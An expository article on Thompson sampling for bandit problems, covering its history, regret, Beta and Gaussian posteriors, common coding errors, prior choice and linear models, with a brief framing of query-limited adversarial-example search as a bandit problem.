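# Thompson sampling in bandit problems and in query-limited adversarial search

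## Bandit problems, regret and limited queries

Thompson sampling is a method for making repeated choices among options of uncertain value. The decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be, draws one value at random from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest value. The method is used in bandit problems, in which a decision-maker chooses repeatedly from the same options and sees only the result of the one taken. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one of two drugs learns how that patient fares on that drug and nothing about the other. Each choice therefore affects both the immediate result (exploitation) and the information available for later choices (exploration), and the best option for one purpose may be a bad option for the other.

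Thompson sampling grew out of medical trials and became popular through its use on websites. Some researchers have since used it to search for inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong, where each trial is a query to the model and queries are limited.

### Origins

William R. Thompson of Yale University described the method in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (1933), before the problem it addresses had its current name. The paper is mostly about how to calculate, from small samples of two treatments, the probability that the first has the higher success rate. Thompson proposed that this probability should determine the share of new patients who get the first treatment. *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview with the statistician Don Berry, points out that Thompson wrote of a "fraction" of individuals and did not quite say that each patient should get the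 treatment at random with that probability, which is how people run the method today. Thompson did not call the policy the best possible, but hoped it would spare some of the "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

Thompson extended the idea to more than two treatments in 1935, but few people took it up. Jacko (2019), surveying the problem's history in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, reports that the mathematician Herbert Robbins formulated the two-option problem again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. The phrase "two-armed bandit" first appeared in 1956 and plays on "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who studied learning in mice and then in people, had commissioned a machine with two levers for their human subjects.

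According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academic researchers largely ignored Thompson's method for most of eight decades, although several rediscovered it independently. Interest surged after articles by Steven Scott in 2010 and by Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li in 2011 showed how well it performed in practice. By 2017 Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix had all used it.

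### Arms, rewards and regret

Most of the theory starts from the K-armed stochastic bandit. In its simplest form, the Bernoulli bandit, each reward is a success (1) or a failure (0). There are K options, called arms, and arm i succeeds with a fixed probability μ<sub>i</sub>, its mean reward, which the learner does not know. The learner pulls one arm in each of T rounds and sees its reward, where T is called the horizon. The key assumptions, listed in Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), are that the learner sees only the chosen arm's reward and that each pull of an arm is an independent draw from that arm's fixed distribution. In one of the textbook's examples, the arms are headlines on a news site and a success is a click.

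Some problems are kinder than others, so the raw number of successes is a poor measure of how well a learner did. The usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Write μ* for the highest mean, Δ<sub>i</sub> = μ* − μ<sub>i</sub> for the gap of arm i, and N<sub>i</sub>(T) for the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)],$$

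where a<sub>t</sub> is the arm pulled in round t. The second form is the useful one: regret is each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls, added up. Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and over 1,000 rounds a learner pulls them 800, 150 and 50 times on average. The regret is 0.1 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 25. The learner expects 875 successes where perfect knowledge would have brought 900.

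The formula uses the mean reward of the chosen arm rather than the reward received, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason regret can never be negative.

Theorists mostly study how regret grows with T. A learner who picks arms at random loses the same amount on average each round, so regret grows linearly with T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, so the learner is in effect finding the best arm.

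The greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the best average so far, fails this test. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two arms whose success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the good arm fails on its first pull and the bad arm succeeds, their averages are 0 and 1. Later failures lower the bad arm's average toward 0.1, but its one success always keeps it above zero. The greedy rule therefore never pulls the good arm again and never corrects its estimate.

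That opening has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and after it the learner loses an average of 0.8 successes per round. Over 10,000 rounds, it therefore loses about 8,000 successes in at least 1% of runs. In 81% of runs, the first two pulls rank the arms correctly and the greedy rule loses nothing more, so the average loss hides a large difference between runs.

More pulls at the start make the accident rarer but don't eliminate it. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) gives a lower bound on regret for a related rule that ranks arms by averages resampled from their past rewards. If the learner begins with k pulls of each of two arms, regret is at least 0.5(1 − μ<sub>1</sub>)<sup>k</sup>Δ(T − k), where μ<sub>1</sub> is the mean of the better arm and Δ is the gap between the means. The proof needs only that an arm with no successes so far has an estimate of zero and that the tie-breaking rule favors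 the other arm half the time. Both can also hold for the greedy rule. The bound is linear in T for any fixed k, but the constant shrinks quickly as k grows. With means of 0.9 and 0.1 and three starting pulls of each arm, the bound is about four lost successes in 10,000 rounds.

Four in 10,000 is a low rate, which matters for anyone with a short horizon. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, point out that a rule which keeps exploring adds regret in every run, whereas a greedy-type rule incurs heavy regret only in the runs where it locks on to a worse arm. When such runs are rare and T is modest, the greedy rule can have lower regret on average. This may well be true for a searcher with a few hundred queries, so the long-run case against greedy rules does not settle which rule the searcher should use.

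### Beliefs as counts

The greedy rule treats an average over one pull the same as an average over a thousand, but a Bayesian learner accounts for the difference. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each arm's unknown success probability. Bayes' rule then updates the prior to a posterior, the distribution over that probability given the results so far.

For success-or-failure rewards the convenient prior is a Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density at a success probability θ between 0 and 1 is proportional to

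$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

A success multiplies the Beta(α, β) density by θ and a failure multiplies it by 1 − θ, so the posterior is another Beta distribution. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, while the distributions for arms that were not pulled stay the same. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every success probability as equally likely. After seven successes and three failures, it becomes Beta(8, 4), whose mean is two thirds.

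The starting parameters have a reading of their own. Jacko treats them as successes and failures that the learner pretends to have seen before the first real trial. In medicine the pretense can be quite literal: Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, describe a convention under which a Beta(z + 1, m − z + 1) prior stands for m earlier patients, z of whom responded. (The two conventions differ by the uniform prior, which is worth two imaginary trials on the first and none on the second.)

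Russo and colleagues use an example to show why the number of trials matters as well as the average success rate. A learner has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm only five times, with 2 successes. Under uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(601, 401), Beta(401, 601) and Beta(3, 4). The second and third arms have similar posterior means, about 0.40 and 0.43, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third still has about an 18 percent chance of having a success rate above 60 percent. If many rounds remain, the third arm is worth trying again.

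A learner that always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean ignores the uncertainty in its posterior, and can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose three arms have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner starts with a uniform prior on each. If it pulls the worst arm first and succeeds twice, that arm's posterior mean rises to 0.75, while the untried arms stay at 0.5. With more pulls the mean settles near 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the learner may never try the others.

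The prior also gives a second way to score a learner. The regret in the formula above is for one problem with fixed success probabilities, and the expectation averages over the random rewards and any randomness in the learner's own rule. Bayesian regret also averages over problems drawn from the prior. For example, a learner who chooses between two arms by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.4 per round if the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.005 if they are 0.51 and 0.50. If both probabilities are drawn independently from a uniform prior, the better one is 2/3 on average and the learner succeeds half the time, so the Bayesian regret is 1/6 per round.

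A regret bound that holds for every problem also bounds Bayesian regret under any prior. The converse is false, because a rule can have low Bayesian regret and still perform very badly on problems to which the prior gives little weight. The learner's actual problem may be one of those. Readers of a theorem about Thompson sampling therefore need to know which kind of regret it bounds and, if the regret is Bayesian, which prior it is averaged over.

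### Two other ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy adds random pulls to the greedy rule so that the learner can recover from a bad start. With a small probability ε the learner pulls an arm picked uniformly at random, and otherwise it pulls the arm with the best average so far. But in the example with 600, 400 and 2 successes, the random pulls go to the second arm as often as to the third, although a thousand trials have almost ruled out the second. If ε stays constant, the learner also never stops making random pulls, so regret is linear again. Slivkins analyzes a version in which ε shrinks over time, roughly as t<sup>−1/3</sup> in round t. Its regret is at most on the order of T<sup>2/3</sup>, up to a factor that depends on K and the logarithm of T.

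UCB, short for upper confidence bound, needs no random pulls. For each arm the learner works out the highest value that the data still make plausible, and then pulls the arm for which that value is highest. In the version known as UCB1, the value is the arm's average plus a bonus of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. An arm can come out on top because its average is high or because it has had few pulls, and either is a good reason to pull it. With a horizon of 10,000, the bonus is about 0.14 after a thousand pulls and about 1.92 after five. UCB1 would therefore go straight to the third arm in the example. It would keep going back for some time, too, since a bonus of 1.92 is larger than any success probability could be.

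### Searching for a model's errors

A classifier is a model that gives each input a label, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. The standard example is a picture of a cat with slight changes to its pixels that make the model call it something else, though any person would still call it a cat. People who evaluate and defend models look for such inputs to find out how easily a model fails, ideally before an attacker does.

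A searcher with access to a model's internals can calculate which small change to an input would change the output most. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include a score for every label or just the winning label. Each submission is a query to the target model, the model whose errors the searcher is trying to find. Queries cost money and take time, and a long run of odd ones may attract the operator's attention. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the searcher may make.

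Query-limited adversarial search resembles a bandit problem in which the arms are different kinds of alteration, a pull is a query, and the reward is 1 when the model makes an error. The searcher learns only about the query sent, and the query budget takes the place of the horizon T. The fit is imperfect because regret measures the reward missed during the search, which may not matter to a searcher who needs just one error.

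The word "adversarial" has different meanings in bandit theory and in adversarial search. In bandit theory it describes where the rewards come from. An adversarial bandit drops the assumption that each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and Slivkins describes its rewards as arbitrary, as if chosen by an opponent trying to fool the learner. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats this case separately from posterior sampling, with its own algorithm, Exp3. In a search for adversarial examples, the learner tries to fool the target model, which may stay unchanged throughout. An ordinary stochastic bandit can then describe the search fairly. If the defender alters the model or its answers as queries arrive, the rewards may work against the searcher, and the search becomes adversarial in both senses.

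## How Thompson sampling chooses an action

When rewards are successes and failures, Thompson sampling needs only two counts per arm. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, give a version that starts every arm at the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). With S[i] for the successes of arm i and F[i] for its failures, the steps are:

```
set S[i] = 0 and F[i] = 0 for every arm i
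for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    for every arm i, draw θ[i] from Beta(S[i] + 1, F[i] + 1)
    let a be the arm with the highest θ[i]
    pull arm a and observe the reward r
    if r = 1, add 1 to S[a]; otherwise add 1 to F[a]
```

In each round, the learner draws a success probability for each arm from that arm's current posterior and treats the draws as if they were the true probabilities. After updating the pulled arm's counts, it throws the draws away and makes new ones in the next round.

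Russo and colleagues print this algorithm beside the greedy one, and the two differ only in the third line, where the greedy learner uses the posterior mean instead of a draw. Using a draw lets the learner escape the trap described earlier, in which the worst of three arms succeeds twice before the learner has tried the others. Under Thompson sampling, that arm's draw comes from Beta(3, 1) and the other two draws are uniform, so the learner moves to an untried arm with probability 2/5. Russo and colleagues simulated this problem ten thousand times. After a thousand rounds, Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm in the overwhelming majority of runs, while the greedy learner was still choosing a worse one in many of them.

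### Matching the probability of being best

Thompson sampling pulls each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best arm. To see why, write θ for the true success probabilities and θ̂ for the draws. Given the data so far, θ has the posterior distribution, and the learner draws θ̂ from that same distribution. The best arm a* is the one with the largest entry in θ, and the pulled arm a<sub>t</sub> is the one with the largest entry in θ̂. Since θ and θ̂ have the same distribution, a* and a<sub>t</sub> do too:

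$$\Pr[a_t = i \mid \text{data}] = \Pr[a^* = i \mid \text{data}].$$

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) defines the algorithm as drawing the best arm from its posterior distribution. The method is also called probability matching, because it chooses each arm with the probability that the learner believes the arm is best. A bad prior or a wrong model of the rewards therefore gives the wrong probabilities.

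For independent arms, the probability that arm i is best is

$$\int_0^1 f_i(x)\prod_{j\neq i}F_j(x)\,dx,$$

where f<sub>i</sub> is the posterior density of arm i and F<sub>j</sub>(x) is the probability that arm j's value is below x. For two treatments, this is the probability that Thompson set out to calculate in 1933. A learner that only has to choose an arm can skip the calculation, as both Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, and Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, point out. One draw from each posterior picks the arm with the right probability. The integral is still useful for reporting how sure the learner is, and Scott estimates it by making many draws and counting how often each arm comes out on top.

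The shortcut matters more when there are many options. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, a commuter has 184,756 routes to work and doesn't know how long each stretch of road takes on average. The commuter draws one travel time per stretch and takes the route that is fastest under those draws. This picks each route with the posterior probability that it is the fastest, without calculating any of those probabilities.

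### A worked example

Suppose arm A has had one pull, a success, so its posterior is Beta(2, 1), with density 2x. Arm B has had n pulls, all failures, so its posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and a draw from it exceeds x with probability (1 − x)<sup>n+1</sup>. The learner pulls B with probability

$$\int_0^1 2x(1-x)^{n+1}\,dx=\frac{2}{(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

If action A has succeeded in its only trial and both actions started with uniform priors on their success rates, Thompson sampling chooses action B next with probability 1/3 if B is untried, 1/6 if B has failed once and 1/78 if B has failed ten times. B keeps a 1/6 chance after one failure because a single success for A and a single failure for B are weak evidence that A is better.

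The table follows two arms from the first round, using invented draws and results. It shows the posteriors and the chance of choosing B at the start of each round.

| Round | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Chance of B | Draw for A | Draw for B | Pull and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 0.62 | 0.35 | A, success |
| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.71 | B, failure |
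| 3 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.22 | A, success |
| 4 | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/10 | 0.66 | 0.19 | A, failure |
| 5 | Beta(3, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/5 | 0.37 | 0.52 | B, success |
| 6 | Beta(3, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 13/35 | | | |

In round 4 the learner pulls A, which fails. This doubles B's chance of being pulled from 1/10 to 1/5, even though the learner has learned nothing new about B. In round 5 B's sampled value happens to be higher than A's, so the learner pulls B. It succeeds, which raises B's chance to about 0.37 for round 6.

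### Why exploration fades without a schedule

With epsilon-greedy, someone has to decide how fast to reduce the share of random pulls. Thompson sampling has no such setting, because it explores only as much as the posteriors overlap, and they overlap less as data come in. In the earlier example with 600, 400 and 2 successes, it pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

Scott uses two arms to show the effect of sample size alone. The first has 20 successes and 30 failures, and the second has 2 successes and 1 failure. Scott estimates from a thousand simulated draws that the first arm has about an 18 percent chance of being the better one (the exact figure for the distributions Scott plots is 16.5 percent). If the second arm has 20 successes and 10 failures instead, its average is the same, but the first arm's chance drops to 0.8 percent. With enough data, the chance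 of pulling the best arm approaches 1. If several arms tie for best, the learner may keep switching among them without losing expected reward.

Exploration also has to fade slowly enough that a good arm gets a fair trial. Suppose A has one success, B is untried, and A never fails. After s successes A's posterior is Beta(s + 1, 1), and the learner pulls B with probability 1/(s + 2). The probability that B is still untried after m more rounds is

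$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{m+1}{m+2}=\frac{2}{m+2},$$

or 2 percent after 98 rounds. It goes to zero, so the learner is certain to try B eventually, even against an arm with a perfect record. If A instead settles at a success rate of 0.9, B's uniform draw beats it about one round in ten, and the wait is about ten rounds on average.

Exploring this way lowers the expected reward in the next round. When A is Beta(2, 1) and B is untried, the better arm has an expected success probability of 3/4. Pulling A would give 2/3, an expected loss of 1/12. Thompson sampling pulls B a third of the time, so its expected loss is 5/36, which is 1/18 more.

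Scott knew of no specific objective that the method optimizes. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, later found one for a single round with two arms. Let M be the expected value of the better arm and x the expected reward of the next pull. Thompson sampling gives the x that minimizes

$$(M-x)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \operatorname{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big).$$

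The first term favors the greedy choice. The second penalizes that choice by ν, which measures the learner's uncertainty about which arm is better and gives more weight to large differences. The minimum is at M − x = ν/2, so the expected loss in the next round is ν/2, which is zero when the learner is sure of the better arm. In the example, ν is 5/18.

The formula does not account for the information the next pull would provide. Thompson sampling therefore does not plan ahead, which may increase its regret. In a simulation by Qu and colleagues with one arm of known value and one of unknown value, a policy that plans ahead had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling.

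### Gaussian rewards and the coin-flip device

If rewards can be any number, such as a time or a sum of money, the usual choice is a Gaussian model. The learner's belief about an arm's mean reward is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and each reward is the true mean plus noise of variance τ². After a reward r, the pulled arm's belief changes to

$$m\leftarrow\frac{m/s^2+r/\tau^2}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2},\qquad s^2\leftarrow\frac{1}{1/s^2+1/\tau^2}.$$

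The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the reward. If the belief starts at m = 0 and s² = 1, with τ² = 1, a reward of 2 moves it to a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2. A second reward of 0.5 moves it to a mean of about 0.83 and a variance of 1/3. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. It draws one value per arm, pulls the arm with the highest value and updates the belief for that arm.

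With an infinitely wide prior and τ² = 1, the posterior after n pulls is a Gaussian centered on the arm's average, with variance 1/n. Hu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (2024) that this version is sound for any rewards between 0 and 1, even though they are not Gaussian. The proofs go back to Agrawal and Goyal's *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013). A draw may fall below 0 or above 1, which is harmless because only the ranking of the draws matters. The Gaussian version explores more than the Beta version. After 50 successes in 100 pulls, its draws have a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the Beta posterior.

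The noise variance may be unknown too. *Ballad* (2026), a system that uses a bandit to choose among language models in a search for better heuristics, keeps a joint posterior over each arm's mean and variance. It first pulls every arm a fixed number of times so that no posterior rests on the prior alone. Each round produces several rewards, and the system updates on every reward rather than a single summary, so its confidence grows with the number of heuristics it has evaluated.

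For rewards between 0 and 1 there is also a way to keep the Beta version, which Agrawal and Goyal introduced in their 2011 paper. After receiving a reward r, the learner flips a coin that lands heads with probability r, and records a success for heads and a failure for tails. A reward of 0.7 therefore counts as a success 70 percent of the time. If f is the density of the arm's rewards and μ their mean, the chance of recording a success is

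$$\int_0^1 r f(r)\,dr=\mu.$$

The counts behave exactly as they would for a Bernoulli (success-or-failure) arm with mean μ, so any regret bound for the Bernoulli bandit also applies here. Rewards in another known range must first be rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Replacing the reward with a coin flip discards information. If an arm always gives a reward of exactly 0.7, one pull reveals its value. With the coin flips, it looks like an arm that succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the learner needs many pulls to distinguish it from one that gives 0.65. Adding 0.7 to the success count and 0.3 to the failure count avoids the extra noise, but the counts then no longer change as they do in a Bernoulli bandit, so Agrawal and Goyal's argument does not apply.

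### The cost of a round

In each round, the learner draws K samples, finds the largest and makes one update, storing two numbers per arm. It does not need to know the horizon. The UCB1 bonus given earlier does depend on the horizon, although Slivkins describes a variant that uses the current round instead. With a few dozen arms and Beta posteriors, the computing time is negligible compared with the time almost any real pull takes.

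Over T rounds this takes KT draws, which Hu and colleagues consider impractical when there are very many arms, or when each draw from a complicated posterior needs a long simulation. One remedy they give is to draw a batch of values for an arm, keep the largest, and use it until the arm's posterior changes. If only a single value were drawn and it was low, the arm could go unchosen indefinitely, and its value would never be redrawn. They also describe a method by Jin and colleagues that draws from an arm's posterior only some of the time and otherwise uses its average. Its guarantees hold only for certain families of reward distributions.

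### Implementation errors

Most mistakes in the code don't crash anything, and the learner may still collect a respectable number of successes. Probability matching gives a simple test. Set up two arms, record one success for A through the normal update code, and then ask for a choice 10,000 times without recording anything more. Correct code picks B about 3,333 times, give or take 150. Common errors give other numbers:

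| Error | Choices of B in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Uses posterior means instead of draws | 0 |
| Makes one draw and reuses it | 0 or 10,000 |
| Records a failure for the arm not pulled | about 1,667 |
| Records the result twice | about 2,500 |
| Draws a success or failure instead of a success probability | about 4,167 |
| Credits the success to both arms | about 5,000 |
| Swaps the two Beta parameters | about 6,667 |

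Using means turns the method into the greedy rule, so in real use the sign is a large spread between repeated runs.

A learner that reuses a draw keeps pulling the same arm, whatever the results, until it draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) holds one draw for many steps because actions in its setting build on one another, and a plan needs time to play out. Pulls in a bandit problem don't depend on one another, so there is no plan to finish. Making new draws from old counts is a much milder problem than reusing a draw. Chapelle and Li updated the counts only every 100 rounds in their main simulations to save computing time, and regret still grew only logarithmically.

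Russo and colleagues warn against simulating an outcome for each arm instead of drawing a success probability, which they call a common misconception. If two arms have 600 and 400 successes in a thousand pulls each, a learner that makes this mistake and breaks ties at random pulls the worse arm about 40 percent of the time. Correct code would almost never pull it. Regret grows linearly because a simulated success or failure stays random however much data the learner has.

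Updating arms that were not pulled can cause two problems. If every arm is updated with every result, all the posteriors stay identical and the learner chooses at random forever. If the unpulled arms are given failures, an arm that has not been pulled for ten rounds looks as bad as one that has failed ten times, and the learner may never try it. After t rounds, the successes and failures recorded for all arms should add up to t, so a higher total reveals either error. The choice of an arm is not evidence about that arm either. *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, an online tutorial, says that the learner should update on the effects of its actions and not on the actions themselves.

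Recording each result twice is harder to notice, because it can look like an improvement. It makes the posterior too narrow, as if the learner had twice the data. When Chapelle and Li deliberately narrowed the posterior in a simulation with ten arms, average regret often fell at shorter horizons, but regret in some runs was very large. A developer who compares averages over a few runs could easily prefer the faulty code.

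A similar mistake is easy to make in the Gaussian version. The formula gives a variance of 1/n, but most random-number functions take a standard deviation, which is 1/√n. Passing 1/n instead makes the draws ten times too narrow after 100 pulls, so the learner is close to greedy.

Copying pseudocode into a live system can also cause errors. The listings by Qu and colleagues generate the reward from the learner's own current beliefs, which is a valid way to simulate problems drawn from the prior. In a live system, the same line would prevent the learner from using rewards from the real arms. Its posteriors would still narrow, but different runs would converge on unrelated success rates for the same arm.

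## Choosing the prior, the reward model and the approximation

Even correctly coded Thompson sampling pulls arms with the wrong probabilities if the posterior it samples from is wrong. That posterior depends on the prior and on a model of how rewards arise and how arms resemble one another. It is often an approximation, because many models have posteriors that a computer cannot sample exactly. A mistake in the prior, the model or the approximation can stop the learner from pulling the best arm and collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

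### Turning past results into a prior

People who run a bandit have often run something similar before. Suppose a news site has tested many headlines, whose click rates average 10 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A Beta(α, β) distribution with mean m has variance v = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), so the prior that matches a given mean and variance has a total count of

$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1.$$

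Here that is 0.09/0.0025 − 1 = 35, which gives Beta(3.5, 31.5). After 35 showings of a new headline, the prior and the new data have equal weight in the posterior mean. If the old click rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the total would be only 8. (Observed rates vary more than true ones because each contains sampling noise. Anyone who doesn't subtract that noise will get a total that is too low.)

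The prior's total count should depend on how much arms differ from one another, not on how much data went into the average. If the old headlines got 3,000 clicks in 30,000 showings, using those raw totals would give a prior of about Beta(3,000, 27,000), which treats the new headline as identical to the average old one.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose the learner knows that arm A succeeds half the time. Arm B succeeds 80 percent of the time, but its prior mean is 0.1. Under a Beta(1, 9) prior, a draw for B exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/512, so the learner takes about 512 rounds on average to first pull B and loses about 150 successes while waiting. A Beta(2, 18) prior has the same mean but twice the total pseudo-count, which raises the average wait to about 26,000 rounds.

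An equally wrong prior that is too optimistic does little harm. If B succeeds 10 percent of the time but starts at Beta(9, 1), the learner pulls it often and mostly sees failures. After about ten pulls, B's posterior mean has fallen to 0.5 and the learner has lost about four successes. Being too optimistic about an arm is therefore safer than being too pessimistic.

The same asymmetry appears in a regret bound that *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) proves for a broad class of reward distributions. For each arm, w is the prior's peak density divided by its density at the arm's true parameters, so a confident wrong prior has a large w. The bound grows with √w log w for the best arm and only with log w for the others.

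*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows how regret depends on the prior in a problem with two arms and only two candidate models of their rewards. If the true model has prior probability p, worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.005 therefore multiplies the worst case by about ten. The upper bounds assume that no single reward can change the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

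In the problem where a small p causes so much regret, arm 2 succeeds half the time under both models, while arm 1 succeeds slightly more often than that under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. A learner that draws the false model pulls arm 2, whose results are equally likely under both models, so the posterior doesn't change. The posterior changes only when the learner draws the true model and pulls arm 1, which at first happens with probability p.

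Liu and Li's proof uses a curious property of the posterior. Let p<sub>t</sub> be the posterior probability of the true model in round t, and let ℓ and ℓ′ be the densities of the pulled arm's reward under the true and false models. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_{t+1}}\right]=\int\frac{p_t\,\ell(x)+(1-p_t)\,\ell'(x)}{p_t\,\ell(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

If the true model's probability p<sub>t</sub> starts at 0.1, the average of 1/p<sub>t</sub> over many runs is 10 in every round. In most long runs p<sub>t</sub> approaches 1, so the average can stay at 10 only if the learner becomes almost certain of the false model in a few runs.

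Bubeck and Liu proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) that Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior. The bound is consistent with Liu and Li's result because a model with prior probability p and regret √(T/p) adds only p√(T/p) = √(pT) to the average over the prior.

### Uninformative priors for Gaussian rewards

Someone with no past results may choose an uninformative prior, which a general rule produces without reference to the problem. This is safe for success-or-failure rewards, because the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), both give the best possible regret in the long run.

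The choice matters more for Gaussian rewards when both the mean and the variance are unknown. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, compared priors with density proportional to (σ²)<sup>−1−a</sup>, where σ² is the variance of an arm's rewards. Four values of a correspond to familiar priors:

| a | Prior | Expected regret in the long run |
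|---|---|---|
| −1 | Uniform on the variance | Logarithmic, with the best possible constant |
| −1/2 | Uniform on the standard deviation | Logarithmic, with the best possible constant |
| 0 | Reference prior | Misses the best possible constant in some problems |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys prior | Grows at least as fast as some power of T |

The trouble starts when the best arm's first few rewards are low and happen to lie close together, because the learner then infers that the arm has a low mean and hardly any noise. Suppose the learner uses the Jeffreys prior and has pulled the best arm twice, getting rewards that differ by d. Suppose also that it knows the other arm's mean, which is one unit above the average of those two rewards. For small d, it returns to the best arm with a probability of about d²/16 per round, so if d is 0.01, the average wait is about 160,000 rounds. Because d can be arbitrarily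 close to zero, the average wait over all values of d is infinite, and it is still of order √T if each wait is capped at T rounds.

With any fixed number of starting pulls, the chance of very similar rewards and the wait that follows them combine into an average wait proportional to

$$\int_0 S^{-1-a}\,dS$$

near S = 0, where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the rewards from their average. The integral is finite only if a is negative, which is where the table divides.

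Honda and Takemura add that the high expected regret comes from enormous losses in rare runs, and that the reference and Jeffreys priors perform well otherwise. In their algorithm, the safer priors also need more initial pulls per arm, five for a = −1 and four for a = −1/2, compared with two for the Jeffreys prior. With 40 arms, five pulls each would use 200 rounds.

### Linear models

In all these examples, pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so the algorithm cannot learn about every arm when there are more arms than rounds. A linear model shares information between arms. It describes each arm with a vector x of d features, such as a headline's length and topic, and assumes that the arm's expected reward is x<sup>⊤</sup>θ, where θ is an unknown vector of coefficients. In a contextual bandit the features can change from round to round, so they may also describe the reader.

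Suppose the prior for θ is Gaussian with mean m<sub>0</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>0</sub>, and the reward in round s is r<sub>s</sub> = x<sub>s</sub><sup>⊤</sup>θ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². After t rounds, the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12(\theta-m_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-m_0)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(r_s-x_s^\top\theta)^2.$$

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is Gaussian too. Collecting the quadratic terms gives its covariance and collecting the linear terms gives its mean:

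$$\Sigma_t=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sx_s^\top\Big)^{-1},\qquad m_t=\Sigma_t\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}m_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sr_s\Big).$$

The learner draws one vector θ̃ from this distribution and pulls the arm with the highest x<sup>⊤</sup>θ̃.

For example, take three arms with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a prior with mean zero and identity covariance, and σ² = 1. The learner pulls the third arm and gets a reward of 2. The posterior mean of θ becomes (2/3, 2/3), so the expected reward rises from 0 to 4/3 for the third arm and to 2/3 for the two untried arms. The two coefficients now have a correlation of −1/2, because the pull gave more information about their sum than about either one.

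All arms must share the same draw of θ in each round. Suppose one arm has a known value of 1, and 99 others have identical features and therefore share one unknown value, with posterior mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw of θ gives all 99 the same value, which exceeds 1 about 16 percent of the time. If the learner made a separate draw for each arm, the highest of the 99 values would exceed 1 in almost every round.

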